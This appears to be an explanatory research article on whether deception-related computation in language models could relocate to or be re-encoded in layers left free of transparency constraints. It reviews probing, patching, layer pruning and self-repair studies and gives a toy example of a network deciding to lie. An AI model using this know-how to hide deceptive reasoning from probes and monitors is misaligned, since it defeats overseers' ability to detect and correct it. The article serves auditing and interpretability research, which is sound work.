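# Can safety-relevant computation move into layers left free of transparency constraints?

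## What it means for computation to move to another layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The calculation depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts, and it runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nobody specifies in advance what each layer should do, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. Some also train networks so that part of the calculation is readable from the start. A *transparency constraint* is any training loss or architectural rule intended to make part of the calculation readable in this way. Layers under such a constraint are *constrained layers*, and the rest are *free layers*.

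Suppose a transparency constraint covers only the last few layers. A model that used to give deceptive answers might stop after training under this constraint, or it might keep giving them but carry out the relevant steps in earlier layers, which the constraint does not make readable. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly precise idea of what a layer does and what it means for a computation to happen "at" one.

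### How a transformer passes information upward

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, an account of a browser tool that lets non-experts inspect such models. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it up through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. A layer does not replace it. The layer computes something from the stream and adds the result:

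$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what that layer computes. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Because attention draws on other positions, $h$ strictly stands for the streams at all positions together. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate MLPs mainly with transforming features and retrieving facts. After the last layer, a fixed *unembedding matrix* $W_U$ converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

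Applying the formula repeatedly gives the stream as a running sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} f_k(h_{k-1})$$

Whatever layer 2 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 30, unless a layer in between subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what they read.

The sum also makes "at layer 30" ambiguous. The phrase can mean the stream $h_{30}$, which includes what remains from earlier layers, or only layer 30's own contribution, $f_{30}$. A constraint on $h_{30}$ also applies to material from earlier layers, which a constraint on $f_{30}$ alone leaves unconstrained.

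### Reading a layer

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the *linear probe*, the simplest tool for reading a layer. The researcher records the layer's activations $h$ on many labelled inputs and trains a simple classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to predict the label from them. Alain and Bengio blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network so that training the probes would not change it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured.

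Later layers gain no new information about the image, since each layer computes only from the output of the one below it. But a linear classifier can read the answer more easily from deeper layers. Alain and Bengio attribute this to the training loss, which directly pushes the last layer to be linearly readable and makes earlier layers readable only as a by-product.

The *logit lens* needs no labels. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) multiplied the streams in the middle of GPT-2 by the model's own output matrix, as if the calculation had ended there. Middle layers often gave a fair guess at the next token, which later layers refined. But in a passage that repeated the word "plasma", the correct prediction appeared only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept some record of the word all along to copy it.

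The lens also relies on every layer using the same coordinates as the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that this fails badly for some models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token. The paper's fix, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for each layer.

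### Presence and use

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that later layers use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the layer-20 activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

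*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. Deleting the features that mattered only to the probe changed none of the model's top predictions, while deleting those that mattered only to the output changed all of them.

A probe's failure to find a property is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the standard view that a negative result shows only that the property is not *linearly* decodable at the point where the researcher looked. This matters here because a developer would hope to see a probe stop detecting the property after training.

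*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The procedure, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), is to run the model on one prompt and save its activations, run it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, replace a chosen activation in the second run with the saved one, and see whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues saved the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. When they patched it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", even though the logit lens had ranked "France" first for that state and "Paris" third.

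Patching an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is *necessary*. Neither result implies the other, and backup components complicate both tests. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other parts of a network compensated for about 70% of the effect of a part that researchers had disabled.

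Patching a saved activation into a late layer can restore a behaviour computed much earlier, because the activation already contains the results of the layers below it. A successful patch at layer 30 is therefore weak evidence that layer 30 computed the behaviour.

### Three kinds of constraint

An *architectural bottleneck* is a stage of the network that has a readable format and that every prediction must pass through. The main example is the concept bottleneck, a set of units, some or all of which carry human labels. The language model Steerling-8B has one near its output.

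An *added loss on activations* leaves the architecture alone and changes what training rewards. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) has a clear instance of the form, though its aim is to limit a harmful shift during fine-tuning and readability is not the point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2$$

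where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $d_\ell$ is how far the activations at layer $\ell$ have moved along a "safety direction", $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $M$ is the set of layers that receive it. Every layer outside $M$ is free in the present sense. The penalty also does not directly touch movement at right angles to the safety direction, even inside $M$.

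A *penalty from a detector* trains the model to lower its score on a probe or similar classifier. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studies this kind of training. Alain and Bengio kept their probes from influencing the model they measured, whereas here the probe's score is used to change the model. The model can lower the score by dropping the behaviour or by changing whatever the detector happens to rely on, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

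In the last two methods, the constraint still influences the free layers. A loss on the stream at layer 30 depends on the weights of all thirty layers, so training can adjust any of them to reduce it. The free layers are free only in that nothing measures or restricts what happens inside them.

### Removal, re-encoding and relocation

If a model computes something unwanted at a late layer, training it with a transparency constraint on that layer can have three results. The model can stop doing the computation (*removal*), keep doing it at the same depth in a form the interpretability tool does not detect (*re-encoding*), or do it at a different depth, in layers without the constraint (*relocation*).

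| Outcome | Probes at the constrained layer | Probes at free layers | Patching at the constrained layer | Patching at free layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Old and newly trained probes both fail | The facts behind the decision may still be readable, but no decision | No swap between the test prompts switches the answer | Same |
| Re-encoding | The old probe fails; a retrained or more flexible one may succeed | Much as before | Replacing what this layer adds still switches the answer | No earlier layer has taken over the deciding step |
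| Relocation | May find the result, or nothing | The decision becomes readable earlier than it was | Replacing the whole stream still switches the answer; replacing only what this layer adds need not | Replacing what an earlier layer adds now switches it |

If the old probe fails at the constrained layer, that is consistent with every row. Patching the whole stream at that layer distinguishes removal from re-encoding and relocation, but it can't distinguish re-encoding from relocation. To do that, an auditor has to patch the contributions of individual layers and compare the results with those from the model before the constraint. Re-encoding and relocation can also occur together. For example, a decision could move to an earlier layer and its result could still be present at the constrained layer in a new code.

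Something close to re-encoding happened with softmax linear units, an activation function meant to make single neurons easier to label. Barez and colleagues write that many features stayed packed together in weakly active neurons, and that a later normalisation step could amplify them again.

### A four-layer example

For example, suppose a four-layer network answers yes-or-no questions, with a constraint on the stream at layer 4 only. Layer 1 extracts three facts from the prompt: the true answer $t$, whether the person asking cannot check it, and whether an earlier instruction was to mislead them. Layer 2 sets $d = 1$ if the last two are both true, and $d = 0$ otherwise. Setting $d = 1$ is the decision to give a false answer, but only in the sense that the output depends on $d$. Layer 3 produces the answer $y$, which is $t$ when $d = 0$ and the opposite of $t$ when $d = 1$. Layer 4 formats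 the answer.

The network's scores are $W_U h_4$ (leaving out a normalisation step). If $h_4$ were the same for $d = 0$ and $d = 1$ on the same question, the scores would be the same too, and the decision would have no effect. So the result of the decision has to pass through layer 4.

Only one bit has to cross, though, because the answer is yes or no. $h_4$ need not contain the fact about checking, the earlier instruction or the step that combined them.

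Even $d$ can be absent from layer 4. Suppose the true answer is "yes" half the time, whether or not the conditions for lying hold. Then the network outputs "yes" equally often when it lies and when it doesn't, so a deception probe that finds only $y$ at layer 4 does no better than chance, although $d$ controls every answer. If $t$ is also readable there, a lie is a mismatch between $t$ and $y$, which a linear probe can't detect when the two bits are encoded separately.

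Real cases should be easier to audit. Lies tend to be biased in one direction, so the answer itself provides some evidence. And because the residual stream is a sum, what layers 1 and 2 wrote remains in $h_4$ unless something erases it. But a penalty on $d$ at layer 4 rewards that erasure, and layer 3 can use $d$ before subtracting it.

An auditor can now patch the network using activations from a second prompt, in which the person can check the answer. Pasting $h_4$ from that run into the lying run makes the answer honest, although layer 4 plays no part in the decision to lie. Pasting in only layer 2's contribution does the same, even though layer 1's record still indicates that nobody can check. Path patching is a finer method that changes only what one component passes to another. If the auditor replaces layer 1's facts only where layers 3 and 4 read them directly, the network still lies,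 because those facts affect the answer through layer 2, where the network makes the decision.

### Early from the start, or moved early

An auditor who finds this decision in layer 2 can't yet conclude that it moved there. Training might have put it in layer 2 even without the constraint, or it might have been in layer 4 until the constraint pushed it down. The finished weights could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a copy of the model from before the constraint was applied, or a twin trained on the same data without it. If the constraint applies from the first step of training, there is no earlier trained copy, so the auditor needs the twin.

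If the decision was always in layer 2, the developer constrained the wrong layer and could extend the constraint downward. If the decision moved there because of the constraint, extending it may just move the decision again, as long as an earlier layer can compute it. Layer 2 can only combine facts already available to it, so a decision that needs many sequential steps can't move very far back. In many cases, re-encoding looks like an easier way around the constraint, since it may only require writing the same value along a different direction. These points are inferences from the architecture. No published experiment appears to have constrained only the late layers of a language model and then checked whether goal-related or deceptive processing moved earlier.

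There is some reason to expect that much of the safety-relevant computation would happen in earlier layers even without a constraint. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a successor to the logit lens that scores each word by how strongly an activation disposes the model to say it, now or later. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". While the model counted, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the readout until the final few layers, where the readout switched to the next token. A constraint on only those last layers would have missed these words.

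## How trained language models divide work among their layers

Whether a decision could move into earlier layers depends on what those layers already do and whether they have spare capacity. Researchers have studied both questions in some detail, nearly always in models trained without transparency constraints. They usually delete, swap or skip layers and see which abilities the model loses.

### Four stages of inference

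Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining, in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. Changes to the first and last layers caused most of the damage, and deleting the first layer severely damaged every model. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle did less harm than deleting one of them, so some neighbouring layers can apparently run in either order.

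From this and earlier work, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. In *detokenization*, the first layers join fragments into words and names. In *feature engineering*, the next layers work out meaning. A probe that checks whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences did best around the middle of the network, where the logit lens still gave only a vague guess at the next token. In *prediction ensembling*, which starts near the midpoint, neurons promote particular next tokens. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. In *residual sharpening*, many neurons in the last layers suppress unlikely tokens.

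Lad and colleagues call this a hypothesis. The boundaries between stages are approximate, one layer can contain more than one stage, and individual tokens may follow different paths. Later work supports the rough order but finds that it depends more on the task. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked multiple-choice questions with the tuned lens and found that models collected the valid options (A, B, C and D) in early layers and chose among them in later layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for scoring given text, while reasoning and writing needed the middle and deep layers.

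### Does the second half of a model compute anything new?

A deeper model could use its extra layers to build on earlier results or to do the same work in smaller steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) investigates which happens, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. Unless the paper states otherwise, its results come from ten problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

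Each layer's contribution, measured relative to the size of the residual stream it was added to, dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. Part of the drop occurs because the stream grows as layers add to it. A later layer therefore has to add more to change the stream's direction, and a common training penalty on large weights discourages that.

The skipping tests are more informative. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt with and without one layer and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, although it affected the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They then skipped the layer only up to a chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on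 those tokens, except for some layers at the very top. Layers in the second half seem to work on the current prediction and leave little for later tokens to use.

#### Residual erasure

The residual-erasure test measures how far into the layers a model uses the information held at a particular token. The researchers replace the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average over many examples, which removes the information specific to this prompt. They leave the other tokens alone and record how much the probabilities of the answer change. If erasing a number after layer 20 makes no difference, the later layers don't use anything from that position. Repeating this for every token and layer shows at which layer the model stops using each part of the question.

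When Llama 3.1 8B solved a sum with several steps, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layer and then stopped mattering at the same depth. If the model had worked out the first step, passed the result to later layers, and then done the second, the numbers for the second step should have stayed important in deeper layers than the numbers for the first. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but the second half of the model again did little with the question's tokens. The 70B model behaved the same way.

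#### The depth score

To test this on more problems, Csordás and colleagues computed a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} e_\ell}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later layers at later tokens. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. A model that uses more of its late layers for harder problems should score higher on them.

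The score did not rise with problem difficulty in MATH, a set of competition problems, or with the number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of chained factual questions. Each comparison used 20 examples per level. The result was the same for the smaller Llama model and the Qwen 3 models.

#### Linear maps between a shallow and a deep model

The last test compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B with Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the large model's stream from the small model's, and measured the relative error:

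$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{14B}}_{\ell} - f_{\ell m}(h^{\text{1.5B}}_{m}) \rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{14B}}_{\ell} \rVert}$$

where $f_{\ell m}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $\ell$ of the large one. If the large model used its extra layers for something new, some of them should match nothing in the small model. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model stretches the same kind of computation over more layers.

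This is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of models, because training all the maps took 80 GPU-days. Even the best-matching layers can match poorly, and the maps could fail to predict whatever the large model does better.

Qwen 3 32B is an exception because it uses all its layers. Its early layers seem to collect information without building on one another, and it starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40. Even in models that underuse some layers, those layers can still be useful. Across 132 open models, deeper models scored higher on benchmarks even after the researchers controlled for width.

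Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached similar conclusions for Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had more effective layers, but the proportion of layers that were effective stayed about the same. Neither harder tasks nor training a model to write out long chains of reasoning raised that proportion. Hu and colleagues attribute the better answers of models trained this way to the extra text they produce rather than to deeper computation per token.

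### A more controlled test of harder problems

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They gave models short family stories and asked how two of the people were related. For example, it takes two steps to work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother if Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father. They used 100 stories for each number of steps from two to ten. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to produce it in one pass without writing out any working. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters.

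The logit lens gave some evidence of adaptive depth in four of the larger models: Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these models, the correct answer began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such gap, but they were also bad at the task.

Curth and colleagues then used activation patching. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", restored the original activation at one token and layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about the changed relation began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer, so the models used more layers to combine information because they started earlier. The information also reached the final token earlier, but this second pattern did not recur with a more varied set of relations. Each test used at most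 about 30 stories.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither found a model that saves a large block of layers for hard problems, and Curth and colleagues describe their own evidence from pretrained models as limited. The studies differ on whether models adjust to difficulty at all. Curth and colleagues think Hu and colleagues missed the adjustment because they used loose difficulty levels and averaged their measurements over many tokens. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues also averages over the answer, so it could easily miss a shift of a few layers at one important token.

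The family stories are probably the better test of whether computation can move between layers, because they isolate the work done in a single pass. However, they cover only one narrow task, and the logit lens can show an answer only in a later layer than the one that computed it.

The story results also complicate the idea of residual sharpening, because they show that the last layers can change an answer as well as refine it. Family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but in almost all the models their probability fell again in the final layers, while the prediction as a whole became less certain. Phi-4-Reasoning answered up to half of the ten-step stories correctly at an intermediate layer, but only 10% at the final layer. Curth and colleagues think this drop was partly because the model expected a different prompt format.

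### Removing layers and retraining the rest

None of these tests measures whether other layers could learn to do a layer's work. Layer pruning comes closer to measuring this, because researchers permanently delete some layers and then train the rest.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, took models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters and deleted the block of layers that least changed the direction of the residual stream. They then briefly retrained each model on ordinary web text, adding small trainable matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

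Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing 45 to 55% of layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. A simpler rule, which deletes the deepest layers but keeps the last one, did nearly as well after retraining. Reasoning was much more fragile, and any pruning hurt scores on GSM8K.

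The MMLU result can be explained without any computation having moved between layers. Retraining improved MMLU scores only modestly, so most of the knowledge was probably outside the deleted layers already. GSM8K is more useful for judging whether computation can move, because the model needed the deleted layers for that benchmark.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested how much of this ability retraining can restore. They removed 25% of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the original models. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required a written answer.

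They then made recovery easier by training all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training set. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

A pruned model has many chances to make a mistake in a long answer, so Shrestha and colleagues also tested arithmetic problems like "(7 + 5) - 6", whose answers need only one token. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% with retraining. When they removed one layer at a time from Llama, arithmetic performance dropped most for layers near the middle.

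Deleting layers and then retraining the model is about the closest thing in ordinary models to forcing computation to relocate, because any ability that returns must come from the remaining layers. But some of the recovery probably comes from fixing mismatched inputs. Deleting a block gives the next layer a kind of input it never saw in training, and retraining can correct for this without giving any layer a new function.

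The amount of retraining also matters. Shrestha and colleagues limited their experiments to what a single GPU could handle, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible. They also tested Minitron, a Llama model that was retrained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. Its developers report better results after further stages of training. A transparency constraint would disrupt a model less than removing layers does, because it leaves every layer in place.

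### Self-repair

A model can also compensate for damage without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts and measured how the later layers responded. In their examples, when they disabled layer 18 this way, the attention block at layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer.

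Measuring this requires two quantities. A component's *direct effect* is what it adds to the score of a token by writing to the stream, with everything else held fixed. The full effect of disabling it includes how later layers react. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

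Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct effect. If disabling a component directly lowers the score by 0.5 but the total drop is only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues found that when they damaged the middle of a network, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Part of this came from another attention layer taking over. Part came from some late MLPs that normally push the leading answer down, which pushed it down less once it had weaker support. The later layers compensated even though training had never disabled parts of the model at random, as dropout does.

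#### Later tests of the effect

Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Self-repair was common there too, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. One cause was that disabling a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales up everything else in it. They roughly estimated that this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

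More recent work casts doubt on the picture of a backup taking over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a signal gradually where earlier studies had deleted it. Their task asked four models for a true-or-false verdict on a statement. They found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, adjusted them by a dose $\lambda$, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of other components $r$ further up:

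$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The signal is normal at $\lambda = 1$, absent at 0, and reversed at $-1$. If a component acted only as a backup, its response would stay flat as $\lambda$ fell and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues mostly found linear responses. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 components already opposed the normal signal, so weakening it reduced their opposition. If this holds beyond true-or-false questions, much of what looks like a backup taking over is components opposing the signal less.

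The effect may also fade as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took six Pythia models and disabled heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence. They compared the models at the point where this directly reduced the correct name's lead over a wrong one by 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of this loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model was left with a loss of about 0.38. Some responses in the larger model still helped, since blocking them made the damage worse, but the net recovery was much smaller. This result comes from one simple task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

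#### Why self-repair is weak evidence for relocation

When a layer is damaged, only later layers can respond in the same forward pass, so self-repair shifts work to later layers. If the transparency constraint were on the late layers, work would have to move to earlier ones instead. Self-repair also happens with the weights fixed, while relocation happens through training. At most, self-repair shows that some models already contain a second way to compute the same answer, which training might then strengthen.

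A second route matters for audits because it can hide the importance of a disabled component and can be hard to spot in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the researchers disabled heads one at a time in the intact model, the backups ranked near the bottom for importance. Ranking heads by how much their role grew after the three main heads were disabled identified the backups far better, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.60 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

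### Is there spare depth in the right place?

In most of the models that Csordás and colleagues tested, the underused layers are in the second half. A constraint on late layers would fall on that same half, so the layers left free would mostly be ones the model already uses heavily. A model can therefore underuse many of its layers without having much spare room outside the constrained ones.

The room left for such computation depends on where the constraint starts. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers. Constraining only the last five would leave layers 41 to 75 free, and on this evidence those layers are lightly used. They also come after the model has gathered most of the relevant information from the prompt, so a decision could plausibly move from layer 78 to layer 70. Constraining the whole second half would leave none of this space, and the decision would have to fit into the first 40 layers,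 which are already heavily used.

The linear maps offer some support for a longer move. If a deep model does in many small steps what a shallow one does in fewer, it could perhaps compress those steps when necessary. The pruning results suggest otherwise for arithmetic, where removing a quarter of the layers did damage that retraining only partly fixed. We don't know whether deciding to deceive is more like recalling a fact or doing arithmetic, and the answer would change the estimate a lot.

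Width could also be a limit. Csordás and colleagues point out that if late layers work independently of one another, everything they need has to be in the stream at the same time. A model that packed more decisions into its early layers would have to carry the results alongside everything else. (How much reasoning the free layers could hold in principle is a separate calculation.)

### Would a late constraint miss decisions that never moved?

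If late layers mainly refine a prediction, the important decisions happen in earlier layers, so a transparency constraint on only the late layers would miss those decisions even if no computation moved.

The best support comes from the test in which Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only for earlier tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the network wrote almost nothing that later positions used. An intention that shapes a whole reply has to be available at many positions, so it would probably have to pass between tokens through the first half, where a constraint on later layers doesn't apply. It could also travel through the words the model has already written, but this test excluded that route by keeping the text fixed. The test used maths problems, though, so extending the result to deception is a guess.

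The case is weaker for a decision about a single token, because refining a prediction can include making the choice. On multiple-choice questions, for example, the models narrowed the output to four letters early and picked one later. The verdict neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found are another example. In Llama-3-8B, the main one is at layer 18 of 32, so a constraint on the last quarter of the network would miss it, but one on the second half would cover it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two verdict neurons are at layers 22 and 24 of 28, so a constraint on the last quarter would cover both.

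So the inference is fairly safe for a constraint on the last two or three layers, but less safe as the constraint extends to earlier layers. Its safety also varies between models of similar size, so a developer would need to measure the depth at which their own model makes a decision. For deception, that means looking at where detectors find it.

### What training can change

Most of this evidence comes from models trained without any pressure to keep particular computations out of particular layers. These models may underuse some layers because nothing in training rewarded using them, and a transparency constraint could change that. Several of the same studies include training runs that give some idea of how much a model's use of depth can change.

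| Training | Effect on the use of depth |
|---|---|
| Training models to write long chains of reasoning (Hu and colleagues) | No increase in effective depth |
| Fine-tuning all weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic (Csordás and colleagues) | Mostly marginal, limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer |
| Fine-tuning small add-ons to the attention blocks of GPT-2 and Pythia on family stories (Curth and colleagues) | Answers readable at about the same depth as before, with more layers used to combine information in longer stories |
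| Fine-tuning all weights of the same models on the same stories (Curth and colleagues) | Answers readable much earlier, and many more layers used to combine information |
| Training small transformers on arithmetic from scratch (Csordás and colleagues) | Later steps of a calculation use deeper layers |

The objection looks right, at least for heavy training. Training from scratch or aggressively changing every weight altered how the layers divide work, while light fine-tuning mostly didn't. In the fourth row, the model's answer appears at an earlier layer than before, which is the kind of change an auditor looking for relocation would hope to detect.

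The answer's earlier appearance in the logit lens may be partly an effect of the readout. Full fine-tuning can rotate the early residual streams towards the output's coordinates, which would make the answer readable sooner even if the same layers still computed it. Patching suggests that the computation also changed, because the fully fine-tuned models passed information between tokens in early layers that the original models used only to piece words together.

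Along with this change, these models lost their general language ability entirely. They had trained for 20 passes over 1,000 stories, with a loss on the answer token alone. They also did worse on stories longer than those in training, which the lightly tuned models could handle. Curth and colleagues suggest that the need to preserve general language ability limits which layers can take on extra work. A developer who adds a transparency constraint would also want to preserve that ability, which should make large moves harder. A constraint applied from the first step of pretraining might avoid much of this damage, because the model would not yet have an established division of work among its layers.

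All five runs rewarded correct answers, and none rewarded keeping something out of a layer. But the training objective did affect how the models trained from scratch used their layers. When Csordás and colleagues stopped training them to predict the text of the question, which is mostly unpredictable, the models used more of their layers on the answer.

The researchers also trained MoEUT, which reuses the same weights at several depths, and it used more of its depth than a standard transformer did. In a standard transformer, an earlier layer has to relearn a skill before taking it over. With shared weights, the skill is already available at other depths, so relocation should be easier.

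## Where signals of deception and harm appear in the layers

A constraint on late layers can push a decision into earlier layers only if the decision was in the late layers to begin with. This section therefore starts with studies that looked for signs of deception and harm at different depths in ordinary models, which had not been trained to hide those signs.

Most of this work studies lies that researchers set up. In *instructed* lying, the prompt tells the model to lie. In *planted* deception, researchers train a secret or a hidden goal into the model and then ask about it. In *unprompted* deception, the model lies without anyone telling it to or deliberately training it to. People worry about this last kind, but examples are scarce. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) write in *Telling FIBS* that models rarely deceive spontaneously, so the team used instructions, deception games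 and disreputable personas to collect lies.

### Holding a word in the activations without writing it

Before asking about lies, it helps to know whether a model can represent something that never shows up in its text, and at what depth. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. To get a vector $c$ for each word, Lindsey recorded the activations after "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The measure was the cosine similarity between $c$ and the residual stream $h$ as the model wrote the sentence:

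$$\cos(h, c) = \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

In every model, the similarity was higher under "think about" than under "don't think about". This gap typically opened in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the very end. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Earlier and less capable Claude models typically had larger gaps.

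The models differed most at the final layer. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline, which Lindsey likens to a "motor impulse", as if the model were on the verge of saying the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to baseline by the final layer, and Lindsey calls it "silent". Applying the same measure only to the final layer of Opus 4.1 would therefore reveal no sign of the word.

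However, a "silent" word can still be present in the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and its component along $c$ is 3, so the cosine is 0.3. If later layers stretch the stream to length 30 without changing that component, the cosine falls to 0.1, although the component is still 3. Lindsey similarly suggests that in more capable models the representation of the next token may drown out everything else. The word would then have little influence on the output, but a trained probe might still find it.

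In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They measured the component along $c$ without dividing by the length of the stream. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of the "think about" instruction rose sharply in the second half of the model and peaked at about 90% of its depth. A constraint on the last quarter of that model would cover the peak.

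They also combined six measures of control into a score from 0 to 1. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and didn't track model size. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, and two GPT-OSS models scored far below the rest. Within most families, newer models seemed to score lower. In two Olmo models, the score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.38 at the end, although no stage of training targeted this ability.

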